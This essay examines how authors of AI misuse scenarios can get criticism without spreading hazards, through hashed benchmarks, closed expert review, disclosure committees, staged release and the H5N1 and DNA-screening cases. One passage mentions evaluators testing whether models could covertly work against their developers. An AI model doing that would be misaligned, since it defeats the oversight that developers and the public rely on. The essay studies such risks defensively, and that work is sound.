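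A proxy is useful only if results on it track results on the sensitive material it replaces. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two AI models on the public and private questions, before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, the procedure cut the models' accuracy from 65.5% and 76.3% to about 30%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the private questions was similar, both before and after the procedure. However, the test covered only two models, and outsiders can't check the private questions. A high score also doesn't show that a model could help with an attack, because it might know the separate facts without being able to combine them.

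Someone writing a scenario can use the same idea by publishing a harmless claim that should be true only if the sensitive one is. In the payments example, the sensitive claim is that agents can do thirty specialists' work in an attack. The public claim could be that agents can do thirty specialists' work on an ordinary software project of similar length and difficulty. Anyone could test the public claim, and a few trusted people could judge whether the comparison is fair.

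Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed printing the questions but scrambling the answers with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. They hash each answer together with its question, so that an attacker can't prepare one table of hashed answers and use it on every question.
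2. They send the questions and hashed answers to an auditor, who never sees the answers themselves.
3. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they feel sure about, hash these answers in the same way and send them back.
4. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes differ.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. Anyone can then hash an answer of their own and see whether it matches.

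The main weakness is that an attacker can hash one possible answer after another until one matches. For a yes-or-no question, this takes at most two attempts. Bricman therefore wants questions with obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash function. One of his settings takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Checking 10,000 possible answers would then take about a week on one core, or under two hours on a hundred. An AI model can speed up the search by putting the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among the first hundred, one core finds it within 100 minutes.

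Bricman replies that a model able to find the answer in a hundred attempts already has some of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make guessing take a lot of computation. But Bricman underrates how much it helps an attacker to have a guess confirmed, which US rules on nuclear secrets forbid. An attacker with a handful of rumoured answers could find the right one in minutes by checking them against a published hash.

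The questions also remain readable, so they may draw attention to a dangerous subject, and visibly hiding the answers may make people more curious. Bricman suggests adding many unimportant questions as decoys, but this makes the scores harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% without answering any of the important ones correctly.

Hashing is even less suited to criticism of a scenario. It works only for answers that everyone would write identically, such as a standard name, because changing one character changes the whole hash. Two critics making the same objection will almost never use the same words.

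### What companies publish

Outside reviewers have begun to grade how much AI companies publish of their own risk scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' safety policies. One criterion is whether a company has a risk model for every area of risk it identifies and has published these models with dangerous information removed. For full marks, the company must also publish the models it decided not to prioritise, its method, the experts involved and a list of scenarios, and show that it made a serious effort to find all the possible pathways.

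Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA scored 25%, five other companies scored 10%, and Microsoft scored 0%. The criterion is only 4% of the total score, so a company loses little by ignoring it. The scores predate the policy Anthropic released in February 2026, and they measure what a company commits to in its policy rather than whether its scenarios are right.

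Meta's policy shows that a company can publish something close to a category-level description. For each catastrophe, it gives the outcome, a short threat scenario and examples of the capabilities that would make it possible. One outcome is the fully automated break-in of a well-protected company network, made possible by AI that can hack at the level of a professional. A critic can dispute whether AI has reached that level or whether reaching it would be enough. However, none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so critics can't check those scores.

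*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what companies should report about tests for chemical and biological risks. The criteria cover whether readers have enough information to judge a test, not whether the test is good or the model is safe. A company must describe the threat behind each test by giving the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the AI capability that would enable it. The standard's sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It treats laboratory technique as a major barrier for such a group, and therefore treats expert advice on technique as worrying. A critic could dispute every part of this description, even though it stays at the level of general categories.

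Under STREAM, a report should also include a sample question from each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, and the scores that would indicate that a model has or lacks the capability. If a company can't publish a detail safely, it should give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. The company then loses no marks for the omission.

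Companies often leave out details that would help critics but not attackers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave test scores without human experts' scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added these, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI's report on o3 showed o3 and an older model, o1, both scoring 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. On a harder version of the same test, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Experts' average scores and the format of a test are no use to an attacker, but without them readers could easily misjudge how capable the models were.

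Other omissions were closer to the sensitive material. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether it tested factual recall or planning. A partly blacked-out question would have helped. None of the three reports gave a sample question or stated concretely what result would prove its conclusions wrong. Safety is a weaker excuse for the second omission, since a company can usually say what would change its mind without revealing anything dangerous.

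### Whether anyone can check a general claim

Critics of secrecy in biosecurity object that general claims may be impossible to check, and that people who make them are asking for trust. Their best example is a proposal that governments stockpile powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood, for use in an extreme pandemic. Respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at a low price of $500 each, plus storage, and would last only about five years. To justify such spending, an advocate must show that a pandemic could do irreversible damage and that ordinary masks would not be enough. Both points seem to depend on what the disease is like. An advocate who refuses to discuss that can't answer objections properly, and people outside the field may reasonably become suspicious.

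Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that broad defences do not depend on specific threats. Good protective equipment and systems that detect many kinds of disease would help against a wide range of threats, including ones nobody has thought of, so people can work on these defences without inventing new weapons. In their guidance, they agree that this caution is "awful" for the field's ability to learn, and accept that disclosing a specific threat to a few chosen people is sometimes right.

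The reply is convincing about which defences to work on, but less so about how much to spend. A black-box virus is enough to show that respirators would help against many diseases, but not that they are worth $40 billion, because that depends on how likely such a disease is. We can still calculate how likely it would have to be without describing a specific threat. Replacing the respirators every five years costs $8 billion a year. If, for illustration, they would prevent $10 trillion of losses in an extreme pandemic, they are worth buying when the chance of one is above 0.08% a year, or 1 in 1,250. The public can check the prices, the lifetime and the arithmetic. People who know about specific threats may be needed only to judge whether the real chance is above 1 in 1,250, and they can do that without publishing what they know.

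### Which disputes general criticism can settle

Critics who see only a category-level description can settle disputes about anything that does not depend on the method. In the payments example, they can find out whether the operators rehearse for outages, how much a day without electronic payments costs, and whether the author multiplied the probabilities correctly. They can show that a claim about AI is out of date by citing how current agents perform on harmless tasks. They can also largely settle disputes about motive, though only by comparison with past offenders.

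Critics can often agree on the best defence without agreeing on the size of the risk. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same measures in the same order, which suggests the ranking is reliable. If one critic thinks a long outage has a 1% chance and another thinks 0.01%, both may still prefer a backup payment system to more guards. Rough estimates are enough for that kind of choice but not for deciding whether a risk exceeds a legal limit, for which Jackson and colleagues say conservative, upper-bound estimates may be necessary.

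Critics who see only a general description can't determine whether the withheld method would work, whether a particular safeguard would stop it, or whether current AI could carry out its hardest step. The overall probability remains uncertain to the extent that it depends on these questions. A critic can say that the 10% chance of causing an outage looks high compared with past attacks, but the author can always answer that this plan is different.

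Readers also can't tell whether an author is withholding a method or doesn't have one, because the published scenario would contain the same six elements either way. A weak scenario can therefore pass for a responsible one. An independent reader of the private notes could vouch for them, as in STREAM, but would need to choose the words carefully. If the reader said "The method works", attackers would learn that the search is worth their time, but they would learn nothing the author hasn't already published from "I have read the notes and consider 10% a reasonable estimate".

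## Review by trusted experts

Reviewers can judge the chance of an outage in the payments example only if they read the author's private notes. In closed review, the author shows such material to a few chosen people and asks for their criticism. Each reviewer could leak the notes, so the author has to be careful about whom to ask and what to show them.

### Choosing and briefing reviewers

An author could proceed as follows:

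1. Write down what is still in dispute and choose each reviewer for a question that he or she can answer. A payments engineer can judge the method, and someone who tests AI agents can judge what they are able to do. A famous name in AI may be able to judge neither.
2. Include at least one sceptic, who expects the scenario to be wrong, and at least one defender, such as a network operator, who could act on whatever turns up.
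3. Send each reviewer only the part that his or her question needs.
4. Agree on confidentiality before sending anything. The agreement should cover whom the reviewer may tell, whether he or she may paste the text into an AI model, and what he or she may say in public afterwards.
5. Ask about general matters first, and turn to the method only if the scenario survives.
6. Use a secure channel for anything sensitive, such as an encrypted message or a conversation in person. A shared online document is a poor choice because it keeps old versions and people can forward the link.

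An author who asks general questions first may not need to show anyone the notes. In the payments example, the criminologist's and the manager's answers were enough to cut the overall estimate to a twentieth. An author who only wants to know whether the scenario deserves attention could reasonably stop there.

Showing each reviewer only part of the material limits leaks. Suppose there are four reviewers, and each one who sees the attack method has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is about 8% if all four see the method and 2% if only the engineer does. But reviewers who see only their own part tend to miss mistakes that can only be seen by reading several parts together. The manager might estimate the recovery time from ordinary faults, while the engineer knows that this attack would also slow the recovery. Neither would notice the mistake, because neither has seen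 the other's material. One reviewer should therefore read everything, although in this example a second person would then see the method, which raises the chance of a leak to about 4%.

### Structured elicitation

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s, collects expert judgements without a meeting. A coordinator sends the experts the same questions, and they answer separately. The coordinator then sends back a summary without names, typically giving the middle estimate, the spread and the main reasons. The experts can revise their answers, and the coordinator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. The main purpose is to keep the most senior or most talkative person from deciding the result.

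Another advantage of the Delphi method for hazardous subjects is that the experts see only what the coordinator passes on. Suppose five engineers read the notes for the payments example and put the chance of an outage at 2%, 5%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The engineer who answered 40% has thought of a better way to carry out the attack. The coordinator can report the middle estimate of 10% and the range while withholding the improved plan, which the other four engineers would have heard in a meeting.

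But the other four now see a high estimate with no reason attached, and will probably ignore it. The panel may settle near 10% even though the engineer who said 40% was right. The coordinator could ask one other panellist to check the withheld reason, then tell the rest only whether that person found it convincing. This exposes the plan to one more person instead of four. The coordinator still learns every improvement anyone suggests, so the coordinator needs to be the most trustworthy person involved.

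The Centre for Future Generations borrowed parts of the Delphi method for *Advanced AI possible futures*. It recruited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and took part in structured feedback sessions that November. Everyone could comment on whether the scenarios were plausible and what they left out, and specialists also got questions about their own fields. Biosecurity experts, for example, had to consider how advanced AI might affect the development of biological weapons.

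The first draft of the scenarios assumed that an AI arms race between states would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long, polarised standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings.

The process was looser than a real Delphi exercise because the experts also debated online and could influence each other directly. Some who had agreed to take part could not do so fully. The project ran until April 2025, and the latest events went into the text without another structured round. A review that takes months will often have this problem in a field that moves as quickly as AI.

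### What AI 2027's private reviewers missed

*AI 2027* had far more reviewers. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text, and the page thanks about 80 of them by name. But one of the scenario's authors said that about a hundred people from companies, nonprofits, universities and government commented before publication. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and at least two people who doubted that powerful AI would arrive so soon, the policy writer Dean Ball and the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus. The same author said that Marcus liked the draft.

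AI 2027 also drew on tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing the companies, governments and other actors in an AI race. More than 30 have taken place, and participants have included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The exercises are a reasonable way to find out whether people in those positions would act as the scenario describes, but they don't test its dates, because play begins in April 2027 with a "superhuman coder" already built.

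In June 2025, two months after AI 2027 was published, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticized its forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist with no special expertise in AI, worked from the published description and about 300 lines of open code.

The forecast relied on time horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, in terms of the time a skilled human would need. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. In one version, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the probability, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

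4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Another reader tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the simulation still put the most likely arrival date in 2026. titotal argued that there was little justification for this curve, and no allowance for uncertainty in the 10%, although it largely determined the result.

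The critique contained several other charges:

- The model fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI research was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made progress only 3–30% faster.
- A graph that the team had circulated as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, not 10%.
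- The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to estimate when AI would match the best humans on it. The code never used that curve. The forecasters entered their own dates instead, and these differed a good deal from the fitted ones.
- The data could not tell very different futures apart. titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 points almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

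The *AI 2027* team accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped one argument for the accelerating curve, promised to explain more clearly where judgement had replaced data, and paid titotal $500 under their standing offer to reward people who find errors. They rejected the broader conclusion, arguing that nobody can forecast something so new from past data alone, that their model was the least bad one available, and that a superhuman coder by 2027 remained a serious possibility. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, was grateful for the critique's substance but thought its demand for a close fit to past data went too far in several places.

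The charges about the graph and the unused curve are the most convincing, because they concern whether the published account matched the actual forecast. Whether to trust the forecasters' judgement about the curve is harder to settle and would take better data. In the critique, titotal at first wrongly said that the write-up left out the forecasters' own dates for RE-Bench, which were in one of its tables, but later corrected this publicly.

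The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the old model and moved the middle estimate for full automation of coding three to five years later. The project attributed this more to better modelling than to new evidence, though a better model doesn't guarantee a more accurate date. The largest change was to the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. The new model took account of diminishing returns to research, and the project reported a bug in the old calculation of the speed-up. titotal had also criticised that part of the old model, though this doesn't prove that the critique led to the change. The new model keeps the accelerating curve, but users can now switch it off. With project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, switching it off delays full automation by five years, to 2034.

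According to a member of the team, none of the private reviewers raised titotal's criticisms before publication. The team had sent the forecast to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. A few professional forecasters did examine it at the team's request, but the team mainly wanted them to estimate the numbers that went into the model and did not specifically ask whether the model's structure made sense. By the same account, the forecast received about 5% as much effort as the story. This is one side's recollection, but it goes against the team's own interest, and nobody has produced a comment that contradicts it.

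A hundred reviewers missed the faults largely because hardly any were assigned to look for them. An author who wants a model checked should name someone to do it and ask that person to examine its structure as well as its inputs. The checker also needs the code, since the description alone would not have revealed that the benchmark curve went unused.

Publishing the code did not guarantee that readers would find the faults either. *The practical value of flawed models* is an essay by someone who had also experimented with the code, and who had set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. That person still had not noticed how strange the curve was, or several of the other problems. Publication made it possible for someone with the right skills, enough irritation and a lot of spare time to find the faults.

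Like the other objections to *AI 2027*, this critique contained nothing useful to an attacker, so the part of the project that gained most from open criticism was safe to open. Many misuse scenarios have a similar part, such as the arithmetic that combines the probabilities. Keeping that part private along with the attack method reduces criticism without making anyone safer.

### A committee that decides what to withhold

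When parts of a scenario may really be hazardous, someone has to decide what reviewers and the public can see. Authors usually decide this alone, and nobody else can tell whether they withhold material to protect the public or themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes that a committee make each decision and that its named members be accountable for it.

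The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but the company still needs a named external reviewer if the researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If people will rely on that claim to deploy a system or make policy, the decision goes to a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on human subjects.

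Members fill in and sign a form with five parts. For the payments example, it might read:

| What the form asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale? | A small group with AI agents could interrupt payments in one region. |
| How plausible is this, and how bad would it be? | Unlikely, but most shops and employers would lose electronic payments for two weeks. |
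| What could reduce the danger? | The author could remove the method, or show it only to the operators. |
| How widely will the material circulate? | The operators and two reviewers will see it. |
| When will the committee reconsider? | In three months, or when the operators have closed the gap. |

When the committee withholds material, a public log records the general category of the material, the level of access, the date for reconsideration and the members who signed. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that it has continued past its reconsideration date, or that the committee was not independent enough. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

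Navaie treats a missing answer on the form as a reason to refuse the restriction. That makes sense for ordinary research, where "information hazard" can become an excuse for hiding weak results. It is a bad rule for attack scenarios, which may be dangerous before anyone has finished assessing them. Lewis and colleagues' advice to treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution fits such cases better. A temporary restriction that lapses unless the committee completes the form would be a sensible compromise.

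Appeals also increase the risk of a leak. If a committee of three hears a case and a new committee of three reconsiders it, at least two more people learn the secret. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking it, two more people raise the overall chance from about 14% to 23%. The log adds another risk, because attackers can infer from an entry that several experts found something worth hiding. The entry should name only a broad category, and authors should use the same wording for harmless cases in that category.

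Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a simpler policy in 2022. It tells staff whom they may share information with by labeling it secret (only named individuals may know it), private (it stays within particular groups) or public. The policy was mainly meant to stop the spread of research that could speed up the development of powerful AI. Navaie's procedure is slower and needs more people, but it gives outsiders a record of the decision and a way to challenge it. A small group writing a scenario could use Conjecture's labels for daily work and call a committee only when someone disputes a label.

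Nobody has tested the committee procedure. It is part of a longer code of research practice, and Navaie tested only the code's scoring system, on eight well-known papers about AI alignment. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 83% of the scores, which suggests that different people can apply the system in much the same way. The test provides no evidence about whether committees would withhold the right things, how long they would take or whether their members would keep the material confidential. The paper describes the code as a well-specified proposal rather than a proven remedy.

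### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies began a large trial of closed review in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, their access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

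Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it cannot simply publish its evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. When something is left out, outsiders can't tell which reason applies. Anthropic thinks a suitable evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish.

Anthropic's rules depend on the evaluator. The company cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval before it publishes anything. Anthropic has said it will consider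 giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

Tighter control over publications about weapons is understandable, but a right to approve the whole report also lets a company block findings that are merely embarrassing. A right to remove hazardous details, like the one the company has with METR, would deal with the danger and leave SecureBio free to publish its conclusions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The terms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo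 may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and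 that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Von Arx's objection matters for any closed review. Employees, in her words, "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who sees only the documents and people the company chooses can check the company's argument but may never learn what it left out. The same is true of a reviewer who gets a tidy summary of a scenario author's private notes.

METR's earlier work shows how a reviewer can help readers who will never see the evidence. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence that is not public. METR (2026) also published its original review alongside the updated one, explained the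 differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Readers could therefore follow how criticism had changed the company's argument.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing from it that was important to METR's conclusions. Critics can therefore challenge the published reasoning without worrying that a decisive fact is missing. They still have to rely on METR's honesty and judgement, but the public can assess those more easily than the hidden evidence, because METR publishes often and others can check much of its work.

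A reviewer of the payments scenario could do the same in a few sentences: "I read all the notes and spoke to one operator. The author removed the method from my comments, and I agree with that. I put the chance of an outage at 4%, not 10%, and my reasons depend partly on the method." Readers could not verify the 4%, but they would know that the reviewer disagrees and why they can't see all the reasons.

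### Where closed review fails

Reviewers often share the author's outlook, because authors ask people they know. Many of the people thanked in *AI 2027* work on risks from advanced AI. The Centre for Future Generations had Kokotajlo and a colleague on its panel, and also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Any agreement between the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never met.

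Adding a sceptic helps only if the sceptic has a definite job. Marcus and Ball doubted the dates, but nothing suggests that either examined the model behind those dates. It is better to recruit reviewers for the skill a question requires, even from a distant field, as titotal's background in physics suggests. After *AI 2027* was published, a climate researcher proposed that scenarios like it should have to persuade a panel that includes critics, or at least appear with the experts' comments. One *AI 2027* author liked the idea of printing sceptics' critiques with the next scenario. Doing so would also give the sceptics a reason to read carefully, since their names would be on the result.

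Leaks are harder to remedy because nobody can take the information back, even if a confidentiality agreement lets the author punish a careless reviewer. The surest protection is to share less. The AI specialist, for instance, may only need to see the comparison with an ordinary software project. A reviewer who does need the notes can read them in the author's office without keeping a copy.

Reviewers may also depend on the author for access, money or future invitations. Reuters reports that experts worry about this at Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own evaluators. Giving reviewers the right to publish would partly help, since a reviewer who can publish a disagreement is harder to ignore. Someone other than the author could also choose and pay the reviewers. Navaie suggests that organisations funding AI safety research set aside 5–10% of their budgets for attempts to refute prominent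 claims. For a single scenario, the author could ask a critic to nominate one reviewer the author had not considered.

The last problem is that few people are qualified, and even fewer of them are trusted with secrets. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests such checks are not yet common.

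Authors can reserve scarce reviewers for questions that require the private notes and ask the public everything else. They can also choose at random which claims the reviewers check, as Navaie recommends for important safety claims, so that nobody can steer reviewers away from the weak ones. Suppose a scenario rests on 20 claims, three of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check five. An author who picks the five may show the reviewer only the strongest claims, whereas a random draw has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones.

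## Releasing material in stages

After a closed review of the payments example, the author has notes and comments that only a few people have read. Some of this material will become harmless, for instance when the operators close the gap that the engineer found, though some will stay dangerous. Staged disclosure means releasing material in steps, to wider audiences or at later dates, as defences improve. Critics eventually see more than they would if the author kept everything private.

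### A disclosure ladder

The research code by Navaie, which also proposes the committee that decides what to withhold, sorts material into four levels:

- Public. Everyone gets the data, the code and the overall results, as far as the law allows.
- Public with redactions. Everyone gets the material except the parts that would give someone a dangerous capability, such as details of an attack. The researchers record why they removed them.
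- Controlled access. Vetted outsiders, such as people who want to repeat the study or attack its conclusions, get the sensitive parts under an agreement.
- Delayed release. The researchers announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

Navaie wants the evidence for a claim to be open even when the capability behind it is not. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the recipe for the drug. The payments example might fit on the ladder like this:

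| Part of the payments example | Level |
|---|---|
| The general description, the probabilities, and the manager's and criminologist's comments | Public |
| The reviewers' reports, without anything about the method | Public with redactions |
| The author's notes on the method | Controlled access, for reviewers who need them |
| The engineer's explanation of why a step fails | Controlled access for the operators now, delayed release for everyone else |
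| The engineer's working substitute for that step | Controlled access, for the operators only |

The engineer's explanation has two levels because controlled access determines who may see material and delayed release determines when. The working substitute doesn't fit the release levels well, because nobody has a good reason to read it once the operators have dealt with it. The author should therefore delete it rather than store it for later release.

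The author should withhold the explanation until nearly all the networks with the same gap are safe, not just the one in the story. Suppose 40 regional networks use the same equipment. Even if 90% of them close the gap within three months, publishing then would leave four networks exposed and tell attackers what to look for.

Announcing a delayed release has the same weakness as a committee's public log, and it may also reveal a deadline. If the group reads "We are holding back a comment on payments networks until March", they learn that a gap exists and how long they have to find it. It would be safer for the author to say that they withhold some technical comments and review them all twice a year.

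### Redactions under California law

California law now requires a version of the second level. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train the largest AI models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments.

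A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The first duty could help outsiders tell whether a gap protects the public or the company's business, but the law gives companies a lot of discretion over how much detail to give. A critic who reads "We removed two paragraphs on the steps of an attack" knows what kind of evidence is missing, but would learn almost nothing from "we removed sensitive information for public safety." A company can defend the vaguer sentence by saying that a fuller one would reveal too much.

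The redaction clause does not require anyone outside the company to approve a redaction or set a date for reconsidering one, both of which Navaie's procedure includes. California relies more on the threat of punishment, since the same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that redacts a failed test but leaves a reassuring summary in place may well break that rule, and the unredacted copy it had to keep could be used as evidence.

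The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, and the public can't obtain them through records requests.

The law does not apply to someone who only writes a scenario, but its two duties are easy to copy. An author can mark each gap in the public text, say what kind of material is missing and why, and keep the original in case of a dispute.

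### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Redaction alone doesn't help people who need the redacted material for a good purpose. The best-known attempt to withhold details of published science failed for this reason. In 2011, research groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but not the details needed to repeat the work.

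Scientists who monitor flu in birds wanted those details, which could help them recognise a dangerous strain early. The obvious compromise was to give the full papers only to people with a legitimate need, but nobody found a workable way to do this across dozens of countries. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay.

At the end of March, the board reversed its advice. It supported the Wisconsin paper unanimously and the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to 6. The groups had revised their papers and explained more clearly how dangerous the viruses were. Most members now thought the details would not immediately enable misuse, and they had heard more about the benefits for monitoring. *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper in May and *Science* published the Rotterdam paper in June.

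The split vote shows that the danger was still in dispute. The result had more to do with the lack of a channel for controlled access than with any proof that publication was safe. Without such a channel, the only alternative to publishing the details was to withhold them from everyone, including the people watching for the next pandemic.

### The Paraphrase Project

Thirteen years later, *Science* published a paper that came with such a channel. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reported that AI tools for designing proteins had opened a gap in these checks. The work, known as the Paraphrase Project, went roughly as follows:

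1. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They realised that the gap might exist, and a few people at the workshop agreed to treat it as a "zero-day", the security term for a flaw that nobody has yet fixed.
2. For ten months, the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to measure the gap and develop fixes.
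3. The team distributed the fixes to DNA companies around the world and held back publication until most had adopted them.
4. Before publishing, the team asked government agencies, international biosecurity bodies and policy experts how much to reveal. Some wanted everything in print so that others could repeat the work and build on it, while others urged restraint.
5. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, without the most sensitive data and code.

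Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of tiered access, which sorts material by hazard and sets stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. The lowest tier holds low-risk summaries, the middle tiers hold sensitive technical data, and the highest holds the software. Anyone who wants the withheld material can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether their research is legitimate. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to share it.

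IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and vetting permanently, modelled on a Stanford study of AI that has funding for as long as the university exists. Few scenario authors could afford this, but a restricted archive needs someone to answer applications for decades, and academics get little credit for that work.

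#### What the fixes achieved

The fixes greatly improved detection, especially of the redesigned proteins most likely to work as the originals do. Press coverage at the time reported an average detection rate of about 97% for that group. The remaining 3% matters because a single success could do serious harm. However, Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that the experiment was a computer simulation, so nobody had shown that the proteins would work. Separate tests with harmless stand-ins found that redesigned proteins do not necessarily stay active, and that the design tools tested could not reliably produce a protein that both worked and escaped detection.

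In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre thought the improvements worked in the cases tested but did not solve the general problem. He saw the withholding of the software as further evidence of weakness, since a robust check would still work if attackers could study it. He may be right about the long run, but a defence that needs some secrecy can still be worth having while people look for a better one. In July 2026, the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, so its members evidently still considered the problem unsolved.

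The project went well as a test of staged disclosure. In its accounts, Microsoft mentions no leak during the two years before publication, and the defenders had their fixes before then. But conditions were unusually good, because the defenders were a fairly small number of companies that all relied on software, which can be updated quickly.

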